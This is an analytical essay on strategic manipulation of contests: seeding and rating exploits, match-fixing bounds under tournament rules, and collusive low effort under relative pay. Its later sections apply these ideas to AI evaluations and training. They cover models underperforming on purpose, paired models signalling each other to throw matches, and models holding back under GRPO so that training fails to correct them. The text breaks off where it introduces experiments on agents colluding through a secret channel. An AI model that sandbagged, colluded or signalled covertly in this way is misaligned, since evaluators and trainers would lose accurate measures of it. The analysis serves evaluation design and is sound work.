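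*A paradox of tournament seeding* describes a hypothetical version of the 2018 World Cup qualifiers in which Uruguay could have moved from the third seeding pot to the second by losing to Paraguay, because the loss would have kept Peru out. In the real tournament, seven of the eight teams in the second pot reached the knockout stage, but only two from the third did. The proposed fix gives each team the highest rating among itself and the teams that finished behind it. A team's rating then stays the same whether or not a team behind it qualifies, so it gains nothing by keeping that team out. Under this rule, the French club Rennes would have been seeded for the 2020/21 Champions League on Lyon's 83 points instead of its own 14.

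Results that count twice create a similar problem. Some tournaments, often in handball, have two group stages. Teams that met in the first don't play each other again in the second, but carry over the earlier result. Csató (2017), in *Tournaments with subsequent group stages are incentive incompatible*, shows that this format is open to manipulation.

For example, suppose three of four teams advance and a win is worth 2 points. A has beaten B and lost to C, and still has to play D. B has 4 points and the other three have 2 each. If A beats D, then C and D are level on 2 points, and C advances on goal difference. A then carries over 2 points, from its win against B and its loss to C. If A draws with D, D advances instead with 3 points, and A carries over 3 points, from its win against B and its draw with D. A advances either way, so it starts the next stage with one more point if it draws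 than if it wins.

### Ratings that reward erratic results

A rating system has no final stage, but past results still affect how much later ones count. In *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, Ebtekar and Liu (2021) explain how this can let players benefit from losing on purpose. Their two examples are Glicko-2, which builds on the Bradley-Terry model, and the formula used by the programming contest site Topcoder.

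Both systems track each player's volatility, an estimate of how widely the player's performances vary, and make rating changes larger when volatility is high. This is partly reasonable because an erratic player's current rating is a poor guide to the next performance. But a player can alternate very strong and very weak performances until the volatility is high, then play at full strength for a series of contests. The larger gains eventually exceed the earlier losses. People discovered such exploits in Topcoder competitions and the video game Pokémon Go.

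This example uses a simplified formula, which is neither Glicko-2 nor Topcoder's. Each contest moves a player's rating one tenth of the way towards their latest performance, or three tenths if any two of their last five performances differ by more than 500 points. A player rated 1,500 has performed at that level for some time and can now perform at 1,800. The table compares playing five contests honestly with deliberately performing at 1,200 in the first and playing the next four honestly.

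| Contest | Rating if the player always tries | Rating if the player fails the first contest on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,530 | 1,470 |
| 2 | 1,557 | 1,569 |
| 3 | 1,581 | 1,638 |
| 4 | 1,603 | 1,687 |
| 5 | 1,623 | 1,721 |

The player first loses 60 points from the bad result but is ahead after the next contest. Both ratings would eventually approach 1,800, so in this simplified system the manipulation helps only someone who needs a high rating by a certain date.

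Ebtekar and Liu call the property that rules this out "aligned incentives". It extends monotonicity to a player's whole history. If the contests each player entered stay the same, along with the other players' past ratings and relative rankings, then a better placing in any past contest never lowers the player's current rating. The simplified formula lacks this property, because raising the first performance from 1,200 to 1,800 lowers the final rating from 1,721 to 1,623.

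Their own system, Elo-MMR, has the property. A better placing turns losses into draws or draws into wins, which raises the estimate of how well the player performed in that contest. The rating balances all these estimates. The parameters that set each estimate's pull on the rating don't depend on the player's results, so a higher estimate can only raise it. A higher rating before the next contest also raises the next performance estimate, so the advantage carries forward. Ebtekar and Liu report that Elo-MMR still gives inconsistent players larger rating changes, so organisers don't have to give up that feature to get the right incentives.

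The theorem holds participation fixed, so it doesn't cover players who skip contests they expect to do badly in. It also assumes that players want the highest possible rating, but a player who hopes for weaker opponents may prefer a low one.

### How often the chance arises

Csató measured one such flaw in *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility*, which simulates the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup. Fifty-five teams played in ten groups. The group winners qualified, and the runners-up went to play-offs. Two more play-off places went to the highest-ranked teams that had won their group in an earlier competition, the Nations League, but finished outside the top two in their qualifying group.

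A team lower on the Nations League list therefore gained if the teams above it did well in the qualifiers and no longer needed those two places. Albania was in Hungary's qualifying group and below it on the list. It had little hope of finishing in the top two, so it could reasonably have planned to lose both matches against Hungary and try its best against everyone else.

Each simulation run draws the groups and then generates every score from the teams' Elo ratings, which summarise their past results. The home team's expected result, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, is

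1 / (1 + 10^(−(home rating + 100 − away rating) / 400)).

The 100 points represent home advantage. Albania, rated 1,556, has an expected result of 0.37 at home to Hungary, rated 1,745. Another formula converts that expected result into an average number of goals for each side, and the program uses these averages to generate a random score.

After all the matches, the program takes the first team on the Nations League list that missed the play-offs. It checks whether that team would have reached them by losing both matches against a team in its own group that is higher on the list. To simulate the losses, it adds 100 goals to the opponent's score in each match.

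A team could have gained in this way in about 1.4% of 10 million runs. The risk was higher when Slovenia and Hungary landed in the same group, which had only about a 10% chance of happening. Slovenia would then have gained by losing to Hungary about 8% of the time, or in 0.8% of all runs.

Csató proposes barring 14 pairings from the group draw so that teams never meet opponents they could gain by losing to. UEFA already keeps some countries apart for political reasons. The change cut the probability from 1.4% to less than 0.013%. It altered each team's chance of reaching the World Cup by less than half a percentage point, except for Slovenia and Montenegro, which probably benefited from avoiding strong opponents. The fix requires the organiser to know before the draw which pairs are dangerous, which was possible here because the organiser already knew the Nations League group winners.

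The opportunities counted in the 1.4% could be identified only once all the other results were in, so the figure doesn't predict how many teams would try to manipulate. Even a successful manipulation would have earned a team only a play-off place, and one in four play-off teams went on to the World Cup.

Opportunities to gain in expectation can be far more common. Csató simulated 2022 World Cup groups whose top two teams would meet the top two of a paired group that had already finished. He counted an opportunity when second place would bring a weaker opponent than first, and the group leader could drop to second by conceding at most five extra goals in its last match. Such opportunities arose with a probability of about 25%, averaged over the pairs of groups. Changing the match schedule and the labels that determine which groups meet lowered this probability by at most three percentage points.

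Csató also weights each opportunity by how tempting it is. The weight is the rating difference between the two possible opponents, divided by 100 times the number of extra goals needed. If the runner-up in the paired group is 100 points stronger than the winner, the weight is 1 when one extra goal is needed and 0.5 when two are. An organiser could use a similar measure to give less attention to cases where an entrant would have to fail conspicuously for a small advantage.

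### Staged contests and tenders for AI

Nobody seems to have documented an AI developer underperforming in an early round of a contest or tender to gain in a later one. Whether this could work depends on the rules. DARPA's and South Korea's contests both let several teams through, so neither meets Vong's condition of one qualifier per group. Failing that condition matters only if a team's place in one stage affects whom or what it faces in the next. It doesn't seem to in South Korea's contest, and it wouldn't in a final where every team worked on the same tasks.

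*Not Yet* (2026) describes a Colonel Blotto contest between strategies submitted by people and by language models. In this game, players divide limited resources among several fields. There were three tournaments, and in each one every strategy played every other strategy once. The organisers awarded points to the top 100 in each tournament and added up the points in an overall table.

This format has no bracket and no vacant places, but the overall table could still reward a loss if each lower place earns fewer points. Suppose a strategy is sure to finish first in the last tournament, and its closest rival in the overall table is second in that tournament. Losing to the third-placed strategy could help that strategy overtake the rival, which would then earn fewer points. This would be hard to do in practice, because each participant submitted one strategy per tournament to play everyone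 and would have needed to know in advance which opponent to lose to.

The flaw in the two-contest example would be easier for an AI developer to exploit. B had lost all its other writing matches anyway, so it didn't need to recognise A and lose only to A. Its developer could have entered a weak writing model from the start, if it could have predicted the other results well enough. An agency that awards places through two contests can remove this incentive by leaving the second place empty when one model wins both, but its trial would then include only one model.

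## Entrants that fix results between them

At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany and Austria played the last match of their group in Gijón, knowing every other result. Two of the four teams would advance. Algeria had finished with two wins and a defeat, Austria had won both its matches, and West Germany had won one and lost one. West Germany needed a win and Austria needed to avoid a heavy defeat, so a narrow German victory would send both through. West Germany scored early. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) recount in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* that both teams then essentially threw the rest of the match. It ended 1–0, and Algeria was eliminated.

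Nobody formally investigated, so the agreement remains a suspicion. The World Cup's organisers have since scheduled the last two matches in each group at the same time. Teams now know less about the other match when they decide how hard to play, although a result that suits both teams in a match can still occur.

Neither team had to give anything up in Gijón, because two places were available. When there is only one prize, an entrant that loses on purpose to help a partner lowers its own chance of winning. Most of the theory concerns this case. Sport is the usual example, but the proofs apply to contests in general.

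### Measuring what a group can gain

In the standard model, every pair of entrants meets once, with no draws. The organiser then applies a rule that gives each entrant a probability (possibly 0 or 1) of winning the prize. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if an entrant that beats all the others is certain to win the prize.

A group of colluding entrants can change the results only of matches between its own members. A rule is strongly non-manipulable up to α, for groups of size k, if no group of k or fewer entrants can add more than α to the chance that one of its members wins. The definition uses the group's combined chance because the members may split the prize or have the same owner.

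If the rule did not have to be Condorcet-consistent, the organiser could remove a group's incentive to fix matches between its members by drawing one match at random and giving its winner the prize. Each entrant's chance of getting the prize would be proportional to its number of wins, so fixing a match would only move a win from one member to another, leaving the group's total chance unchanged. But in a pool of 20, an unbeaten entrant has won only 19 of the 190 matches, so it would miss the prize 90% of the time.

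As Schneider and colleagues explain, Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved in 2009 that pairs of entrants can manipulate every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule. Altman and Kleinberg extended this to randomized rules in 2010. Schneider and colleagues therefore kept Condorcet-consistency and asked how small α could be.

### Why a pair can always gain a third

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Whatever rule the organiser uses to pick a winner, the three models' chances of winning add up to 1. Each model belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' joint chances of winning add up to 2. At least one pair must therefore have a joint chance of 2/3 or less.

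If that pair is A and B, A can deliberately lose to B. B then beats both other models, so any Condorcet-consistent rule gives it the prize for certain. The pair's joint chance of winning rises from at most 2/3 to 1, a gain of at least 1/3. The other two pairs can do the same, since B can lose to C and C can lose to A. Adding models that lose to all three does not change this, so the limit holds for every pool of three or more.

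A deterministic rule does much worse on this example. If the organiser always picks A, then B and C can raise their combined chance of being picked from 0 to 100% by fixing their match.

Choosing the entrant with the most wins is also a poor defence, even if the organiser breaks ties by lot. Suppose 21 models are arranged in a circle, and each beats the next ten and loses to the other ten. All of them have ten wins, so a draw by lot gives any two neighbours a joint chance of 2 in 21, or about 10%. If the one that would have won their match loses on purpose, the other has eleven wins and takes the prize outright. This raises the pair's joint chance by about 90 percentage points, and the gain approaches 100 points as the pool grows.

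### How a random bracket reaches the limit

Schneider and colleagues proved that in a knockout with a random draw, two entrants who fix their match can add at most 1/3 to the probability that one of them wins the tournament. No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a lower limit. If the number of entrants isn't a power of two, the organiser fills the empty places with dummies that lose to every real entrant.

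For example, when all four entrants in a pool try to win, Y beats X, Z beats Y, X beats Z, and W loses to everyone. But X and Y have agreed that Y will lose to X if they meet.

| First-round matches | Winner if Y tries | Winner if Y loses to X on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| X–Y and Z–W | Z | X |
| X–Z and Y–W | Y | X |
| Y–Z and X–W | X | X |

Fixing helps the pair only in the first draw, where Y would otherwise beat X and then lose to Z. In the second draw, X eliminates Z, so X and Y meet in the final. In the third, Z eliminates Y, and X then beats Z. The fix therefore raises the pair's chance of winning from 2/3 to 1.

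The general proof shows that there are at least two harmless draws for every draw that offers a gain. A draw offers a gain only if X and Y would meet and Y, after beating X, could still lose a later match. Let Z be the last opponent on Y's path who can beat Y. If we swap X's section of the bracket with Z's, which is the same size, Y loses to Z before it can meet X, so there is no match to fix. If we instead swap Y's section with Z's, Y can beat everyone it would face after X. If X and Y meet, the pair wins without cheating.

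These two swaps turn the first draw in the table into the third and the second. In larger brackets, extra swaps ensure that two different starting draws never produce the same harmless draw. The two kinds of swap can't produce the same draw either, because Z is in Y's path after one kind and in X's path after the other. So at most a third of all draws offer the pair any gain.

This limit applies only before the draw is known. Once X and Y see that they are in the first bracket in the table, fixing their match raises their chance from 0 to 100%. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the bracket as late as possible, though this inconveniences athletes and may hurt ticket sales. They also expect that heavy punishments may be necessary even under the best rule. For example, if fixing a match adds one third to the probability of winning a 9 million dollar prize, the fix is worth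 3 million dollars on average. If the organiser catches one pair in four, the penalty must exceed 12 million dollars to deter fixing.

### Larger groups

Three colluders can gain more than two can. Suppose five models are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two. Any model can form a group with the two that beat it, and at least one of these five groups has a combined chance of winning of at most 3/5. If the other two members lose to that model on purpose, it is unbeaten and the group's chance rises to 1, a gain of at least 2/5. For groups of k, the same argument gives a minimum gain of (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which approaches 1/2 as k grows.

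Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule would achieve this minimum. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019) disproved this in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*. They took an example with six teams and replaced each team with a ring of copies. In the resulting pool of 1,878 teams, every Condorcet-consistent rule lets some group of up to 939 gain more than 1/2. They acknowledge that a conspiracy of 939 teams is unlikely.

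They also found a Condorcet-consistent rule that limits the gain to 2/3 for groups of any size. But under this rule, a single entrant can sometimes improve its chance of winning overall by losing a match.

*On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* describes a rule without that defect. When some entrant is nearly unbeaten, the rule gives most of the probability of winning to a few significant entrants. By fixing the matches between them, a pair can raise its combined probability of winning by at most 1/3, and a group of three by at most 1/2. No entrant can gain by deliberately losing a match on its own. It is not known whether any rule can lower the limit for groups of three to 2/5.

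### Uncertain results and several prizes

The results above assume that colluders know how every match would turn out. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (Ding and Weinberg, 2021) covers pairs that must decide whether to fix their match before they know the other results. If all results are independent and no entrant has more than a 1/2 + ε chance of winning any match, the random bracket limits a pair's gain to ε/3 + 2ε²/3. No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a lower limit.

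| Best chance any entrant has in a match | Most a pair can gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 4.0 |
| 70% | 9.3 |
| 80% | 16.0 |
| 90% | 24.0 |
| 100% | 33.3 |

The circle of three models reaches this limit. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The random bracket lets one model skip the first round, and if everyone tries, each wins a third of the time. Now suppose A agrees to lose to B. When C skips the first round, it meets B in the final and wins 40% of the time. Otherwise, C has to beat both A and B, which happens 24% of the time. C's overall chance is (40 + 24 + 24)/3, or 29.3%, so A and B's combined chance rises by 4 percentage points.

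This is reassuring for contests between closely matched models, but the guarantee depends on the most lopsided match in the pool. One model that almost always loses to the leader pushes the limit back towards a third, even if the actual opportunity is smaller. The guarantee also depends on the results staying unknown. If an organiser publishes them as they come in, as happened in Gijón, the last entrants to play face little uncertainty.

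Rewards for lower places can also reduce the problem. If an organiser paid a fixed sum for every win, fixing a match would only move money between members of the group. A full ranking can have the same effect if the prizes fall in equal steps, such as 90, 60, 30 and 0. To produce the ranking, the organiser picks an entrant at random, places everyone who beat it above and everyone who lost to it below, and then repeats this within each part. On average, the number of rivals that finish below an entrant equals its number of wins, so no group of any size can raise its expected total by fixing matches between its members. An unbeaten entrant always finishes first.

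If the steps between prizes are unequal, a pair may again gain by fixing results, but never more than a third of the first prize. Where rankings bring in customers, second place is probably worth much less than first, so equal steps seem unlikely.

### Entrants that would rather win themselves

Match-fixing seems rarer than these results might suggest. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue suggest several reasons in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (2024). The winner may not share the prize as promised, the organiser may punish the loser, and a defeat may damage the loser's reputation.

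A selfishness parameter, λ, represents these obstacles. An entrant agrees to lose only if the pair's joint chance of winning rises by more than λ times the chance it gives up. If λ is 0, the entrant cares only about the joint chance. If λ is 1, it gives up 10 percentage points only if its partner gains more than 20. As λ grows, it comes to care only about its own chance of winning.

No Condorcet-consistent rule prevents manipulation when λ is below 1. If each model in the circle of three has a 1/3 chance of being selected and A deliberately loses to B, A's chance falls by 1/3 and B's rises by 2/3. Their joint gain is 1/3, which equals A's loss, so the deal is worthwhile for any λ below 1.

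Unequal chances don't help. If the chances are a, b and c, preventing all three deals requires:

- 1 − b ≤ (λ + 1)a
- 1 − c ≤ (λ + 1)b
- 1 − a ≤ (λ + 1)c

Since a + b + c = 1, adding the three lines gives 2 ≤ λ + 1, so λ must be at least 1. This proof assumes that no entrant gains by losing alone, but the result holds without that assumption. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue conjectured that some rule works at λ = 1, and confirmed by computer that such rules exist for up to six entrants.

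For years, every known rule either needed a λ that grew with the size of the pool or failed at every λ. The difficult case is a strong favourite that loses to one weak rival. Suppose 16 models are ranked by strength, and each beats every model below it, except that the weakest beats the strongest. The weakest has almost no chance of winning the prize, so it gives up little or nothing by losing to the strongest.

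Two recent papers address this case by giving the weak rival something to lose. *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness* (Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang, December 2025) presents a rule that works at λ = 11 for pools of any size. Under this rule, an entrant's score rises steeply with its number of wins and includes credit for the strength of the entrants it beat.

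In *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (September 2026), Ding, Li and Wang lowered this to λ = 2. Their rule gives a bonus for beating an entrant with no other losses, because reversing that match would leave the entrant unbeaten. They disclose that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the parameter calculations and materially affected the section on this rule, and say that they verified the results themselves. Whether λ = 1 is possible for every pool remains open.

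The table compares four rules on the pool of 16. In Randomized Death Match, which Ding and Weinberg introduced, the organiser repeatedly draws two surviving entrants and eliminates the loser of their match. The figures for the 2026 rule come from applying its published formula to this example.

| Rule | Strongest model's chance | Weakest model's chance | Pair's joint gain from the fix, in points | Points the strongest gains per point the weakest gives up |
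|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unbeaten model wins, otherwise equal lots | 6.3% | 6.3% | 87.5 | 15 |
| Random bracket | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7 | no limit |
| Randomized Death Match | 87.5% | 0.8% | 11.7 | 15 |
| 2026 rule (λ = 2) | 44.1% | 21.0% | 35.0 | 2.7 |

Under the random bracket, the weakest model can never win, so even a selfish entrant would lose nothing by helping. Under the 2026 rule, it would give up a 21% chance of winning, but the pair's joint gain is 35 points, more than the random bracket allows in any pool. The 2026 rule is therefore better when the organiser is worried about independent rivals, and the random bracket is better when the worry is partners that share everything.

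The two recent papers also measure the factor by which a pair can multiply its joint chance. The circle of three again sets a minimum, here 1.5, since some pair can go from at most 2/3 to 1. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang achieved a factor of 3.5, and Ding and colleagues then proved that Randomized Death Match achieves 1.5. The random bracket has no such limit, because a pair can start with no chance, as X and Y do under a rule that always uses the first draw in the earlier table.

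In a knockout tournament with a random draw, two models can gain by fixing a match even when there are only four entrants. Suppose Y beats only X, X beats only W, W beats Y and Z, and Z beats X and Y. Neither X nor Y can win the two matches needed to win the tournament, so their joint chance of winning is zero. If Y loses to X on purpose, X wins the tournament whenever the first-round matches are X–Y and W–Z, which happens in one draw out of three.

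### Two models from one developer

Both Schvartzman et al. and Ding and Weinberg give the example of a company that sponsors two teams in the same video-game competition. By inference, a developer with two models in a pool is in the same position. It collects the prize whichever model wins, so its λ is 0 and no Condorcet-consistent rule can remove every opportunity to fix results. It also doesn't need to trust a partner or arrange a payment.

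The developer has to control a single result, which is difficult in anonymous comparisons. It would be easier in contests where models play or negotiate with each other over many turns. A model could identify itself through an unusual opening move, and its partner could start losing on purpose. In a game like Colonel Blotto, players commit their resources without seeing each other's moves, so they have no chance to send such a signal.

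An organiser who knows which models have the same developer can ignore the matches between them, so that fixing those matches achieves nothing. But if A and B in the circle of three had the same developer, ignoring their match would erase B's only defeat, and the developer would win the prize without cheating. Allowing only one entry per developer avoids this and also limits the use of clones, which are near-identical copies of a model. Neither measure stops separate developers from agreeing to fix matches, or a developer from entering a second model under another company's name.

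### What a random winner costs buyers

Random rules are easiest to justify when there is one prize, such as a grant. Buyers who use a ranking to choose a model want to know which model is better, and a lottery may mislead them.

Nothing is lost when one model beats all the others, because every Condorcet-consistent rule selects it. But such a model may be uncommon in a noisy evaluation. In a pool of 16, a model with an independent 90% chance of winning each comparison has about a 21% chance of beating all 15 rivals. Collecting more votes for each pair would make an unbeaten model more likely, but would cost more.

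When no entrant beats all the others, a random bracket can select a clearly inferior one. Schvartzman and colleagues give an example with eight entrants in which H beats A and everyone A beats, yet A wins under some draws. They also cite Spain, which won the 2010 World Cup after losing its first match to Switzerland, a loss that would have eliminated it in a knockout tournament.

Their own rule, Randomized King of the Hill, avoids the first problem. If no entrant is unbeaten, the organiser picks one at random, removes it and every entrant it beat, and repeats this with the rest. An entrant like A can never win, and a pair can still gain at most 1/3. But the result still depends partly on luck. The 2026 rule can be even more misleading. In the pool of 16, it gives a model that lost 14 of its 15 matches a 21% chance of winning, while the second-strongest model, which lost only to the strongest,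 gets about 17%.

The organiser could publish all the match results for buyers and use chance only to award the prize. This preserves the information, but if buyers favour the model with the most wins, first place in the published table becomes a prize too, and chance no longer protects it from result-fixing. Publishing each model's probability of winning has the same weakness, because buyers can pick the highest.

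For a ranking meant to guide purchases, it therefore seems better to keep a definite order and make matches harder to fix. An organiser can hide opponents' identities, withhold results until testing ends, and require developers to declare which entrants they own or fund.

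## Joint low effort when reward depends on relative results

When an organiser compares the entrants in a pool only with each other, they can all reduce their effort by the same amount without changing their rankings. Unlike match-fixing, this doesn't require any entrant to lose. The organiser then pays the same prize for worse work. Economists have studied this problem mainly in workplaces, where employers often pay or promote people by comparing them with their colleagues.

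### Why organisers compare at all

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled workers whose output is the sum of their effort and their luck. The employer can pay for each unit of output, pay more to anyone who passes a fixed standard, or hold a contest between two workers with a larger prize for the winner. In the contest, each worker adds effort until

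cost of one more unit of effort = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × g(0),

where g(0) is the probability density of the two workers having equal luck. A little extra effort changes the result only when the contest is close. When luck varies a lot, close contests are rarer, and the employer needs a bigger gap between the prizes to get the same effort. If the workers don't mind risk, all three methods can produce the same efficient level of effort.

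A contest therefore needs some other justification. One is that ranking people can be easier than measuring how much each produced. Another is that comparison cancels out a shared shock, an unforeseen influence on everyone's results, such as test questions that turn out harder than intended. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, write each worker's output as z + η, where z depends on that worker's own effort and luck and η is the shared shock. Since η is the same for everyone, the worker with the higher z always ranks higher.

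The drawback of rewarding relative results is that a rival's luck also affects the result. Suppose luck varies each model's score with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the difficulty of the test moves all scores together.

| How much difficulty varies | Random error if the organiser judges a model alone | Against one rival | Against the average of nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 3.2 points |
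| By 10 points | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | 3.2 points |

Green and Stokey proved a similar pattern for workers who dislike risk. Without a shared shock, the best individual contracts are better for the employer than the best contest. If the shock varies widely enough, the contest is better, and with enough contestants it does as well as if the employer could observe the shock. The employer doesn't need to know how widely the shock varies. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, likewise see an advantage in relative pay adjusting automatically when conditions change for everyone.

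Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that competition between workers helps only by giving the employer information. This suggests that if the organiser of an AI evaluation already knows how hard the questions are, comparing the entrants adds noise and gives them an opportunity to collude. Comparison also removes only the part of a shock that affects all entrants equally. For example, a test with more diagrams than planned hurts models that read images badly, and ranking the models doesn't correct for that.

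Lazear and Rosen assumed that contestants don't communicate or collude, and that nobody knows who their opponent will be when they decide how much to invest. The few companies that build the most capable AI models know who their rivals are, and they compete again with every release.

### A prize of 100 and an effort cost of 20

Suppose two entrants compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the better one or is split if they are equal. Each can make a high effort, which costs 20, or a low effort, which costs nothing. If only one makes a high effort, it wins. The table shows an entrant's winnings minus the cost of its effort.

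| | The other makes a high effort | The other makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 30 | 80 |
| Low effort | 0 | 50 |

In a single round, high effort is better for each contestant whatever the other contestant does, so both choose it and end up with 30 each, rather than the 50 each they would have if both made a low effort. The prize money is the same either way, so the extra 20 each comes from effort that the organiser no longer gets.

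If the contest repeats, the entrants can sustain low effort without a contract. Each makes a low effort until the other makes a high effort, then switches permanently to high effort. The first entrant to switch gets 80 points instead of 50 in that round, but 30 instead of 50 in every later round. The discount factor δ is how much a point in the next round is worth now, and it is lower if the entrants are impatient or the contest may not continue. The later losses are worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today, which equals or exceeds the initial gain of 30 if δ is at least 0.6.

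An organiser can raise that threshold by adding entrants or by delaying prizes and results. With the same prize, the threshold is 0.7 for three entrants and about 0.73 for four, because each entrant's share under joint low effort is smaller, which makes the whole prize more tempting. If the organiser pays prizes and publishes results only after every second round, an entrant can win twice before the other reacts, and the threshold for two entrants rises to about 0.77. A known final round should in theory remove the arrangement. Entrants have no reason to hold back in the last round, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

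Joint low effort among AI developers is an inference, and some conditions make it less likely. A newcomer that makes a high effort takes the whole prize, so the arrangement has to include every developer that might enter. Both developers also prefer to make a high effort if a better model brings its developer more than 20 outside the contest, from customers who ignore the ranking. Joint low effort therefore seems more likely on something that customers barely notice, such as a costly safety measure, than on general ability.

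### Fixed standards, reference models and unequal terms

Suppose the organiser instead pays 50 to each entrant that reaches a fixed standard, which normally takes high effort. An entrant then gets 30 for high effort and nothing for low effort, whatever the other does. If the two agreed to make a low effort, each would lose 30.

But rewards again depend on the test's difficulty, which affects all entrants. If the questions are too hard, everyone fails, and if they are too easy, everyone passes, so effort makes a difference only when the difficulty is in between. Since effort costs 20 and can earn 50, it is worthwhile only if that happens at least 40% of the time. Suppose the organiser misjudges the difficulty, so that the test is too hard 45% of the time and too easy 20% of the time. Effort then makes a difference only 35% of the time, so neither entrant has a reason to try. The contest for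 100 wouldn't have this problem, as long as the better entrant still scored higher on an unusually hard or easy test.

With AI models, the organiser can keep most of both advantages by running a few older models, which no longer change, on the same questions and paying each entrant by how far it exceeds their average. A harder test lowers the old models' scores too, so the effect of difficulty largely cancels out. The entrants can't gain by easing off together, because that doesn't lower the old models' average. This works only while the old models respond to difficulty in roughly the same way as the new ones. Once the old models fail nearly every question, their scores no longer show whether this year's test is harder than last year's. If the questions have leaked into the new models' training data, all the entrants will seem to have improved.

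Regulators face a similar problem with local monopolies such as water companies. They can't easily tell how cheaply a company could operate, so under yardstick regulation they base what it may charge on what similar companies spend. Suppose two companies each have costs of 100 million, which they could cut to 80 million by spending 10 million on reorganisation. Each may charge its customers a total equal to the other's costs plus 15 million. If both reorganise, each makes 5 million. If neither does, each makes 15 million, and each company's customers pay 20 million more. A company that reorganises alone makes 25 million, so the incentives are the same as in the contest for 100.

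Economic theory also offers contracts designed to withstand collusion. Ishiguro (2004), in *Collusion and Discrimination in Organizations*, argues that an employer may do best to give identical workers different terms. For example, suppose the organiser of the contest for 100 pays A 50 for reaching the fixed standard and B 50 for doing at least as well as A. If both make a high effort, they have 60 between them after costs. If both make a low effort, A gets nothing and B gets 50. No division of that 50 could give both of them the 30 they would get by trying, so they can't both gain from agreeing to make a low effort, even if they can pay each other. But A bears the whole risk of a badly judged test, and could reasonably call this unfair.

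### Fruit pickers and a boycotted exam

The best field evidence comes from a study of fruit pickers, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005). It compared their productivity under relative pay, where one person's extra effort reduced what the others earned, and under piece rates, where it didn't. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates.

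The workers held back most when they worked beside friends, and only when they and their co-workers could watch each other. Under piece rates, it made no difference who worked with whom. Someone who held back purely out of kindness would do so unseen as well, so the study rules out pure altruism. The pattern fits the repeated game, in which an entrant holds back only if it can tell whether the others are doing the same. It would also fit workers who dislike being seen to harm their friends, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, the results suggest that an organiser can weaken joint low effort by making it harder for entrants to observe each other. AI developers can see every score on a public leaderboard, though not how hard their rivals are working.

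In December 2012, students in three programming courses at Johns Hopkins University went further and boycotted their final exams, using social networks to organise. Their lecturer, Peter Fröhlich, counted the highest mark in each exam as 100% and scaled the other marks to it, so a top score of 36 out of 40 would earn full marks, as Washington Monthly explained. According to *Students boycott final to challenge professor's grading policy and get As* (2013), the highest mark in each class was therefore zero, and everyone got an A. The students waited outside the room, ready to go in if anyone else did. The published accounts all draw on one article by Zack Budryk in *Inside Higher Ed*.

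Boing Boing's *Students get class-wide As by boycotting test, solving Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) compared the boycott to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement, as in a single round of the contest for 100. The comparison isn't quite right, because a student who went in alone would have got 100%, the same as if everyone had stayed outside. Andrew Kelly, one of the organisers, made this point and added that studying enough to be sure of full marks would have taken time away from other exams. Since nobody could gain by breaking the boycott, it didn't need future rounds to keep students cooperating. The only danger was that somebody might go in out of fear that others would, and the students prevented this by waiting together at the door.

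Fröhlich changed his grading system afterwards. A small change, such as scaling the marks only if the best one was above 10 out of 40, would have been enough to stop a full boycott. The students could still have agreed to all aim for 11, but that would have been much harder to organise than staying outside, because any student could accidentally have done better.

### Training that compares a model's answers with each other

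Developers also use relative scores to train models. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the entrants are several answers that a single model writes to the same question. A program scores the answers, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

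Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, and each scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If two are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right answer then gets a weight of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

The eight answers can all be poor without any communication between them, because they come from the same model in response to the same question, and any tendency the model has will affect them all. If a model recognised a certain kind of question and always answered it badly, the eight answers would get equal scores and training would not correct the habit. A developer with several entrants in one pool can likewise coordinate low effort without having to trust a partner.

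The habit would have to be very reliable, though. If the model gives a good answer by accident once in a thousand tries, about 80 in 10,000 groups contain one, and in each of them the single good answer gets a weight of about +2.6. As in the contest for 100, breaking the pattern earns the largest reward, and here training then makes good answers more common.

The comparison is not really the cause, because the same problem would arise if the developer subtracted a fixed number instead of the group's average. Training would then push down the probability of each bad answer a little, but the probabilities of all answers have to add up to 1, so these changes cancel out on average when every answer earns the same score. No training method that learns only from the model's own answers can reinforce a good answer that the model never gives. A more direct remedy is to show the model good answers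 from another source, such as people or another model.

Researchers have deliberately built models that hold back during this kind of training, and some of them did avoid learning the skill being trained. This shows that models can hold back, but not that they do so without being built to.

### Language-model agents with a secret channel

Two sets of experiments from 2026 are relevant to whether separate AI systems could agree to hold back. Both tested whether language models collude when they have an opportunity, but neither used an evaluation that ranked the models by score.

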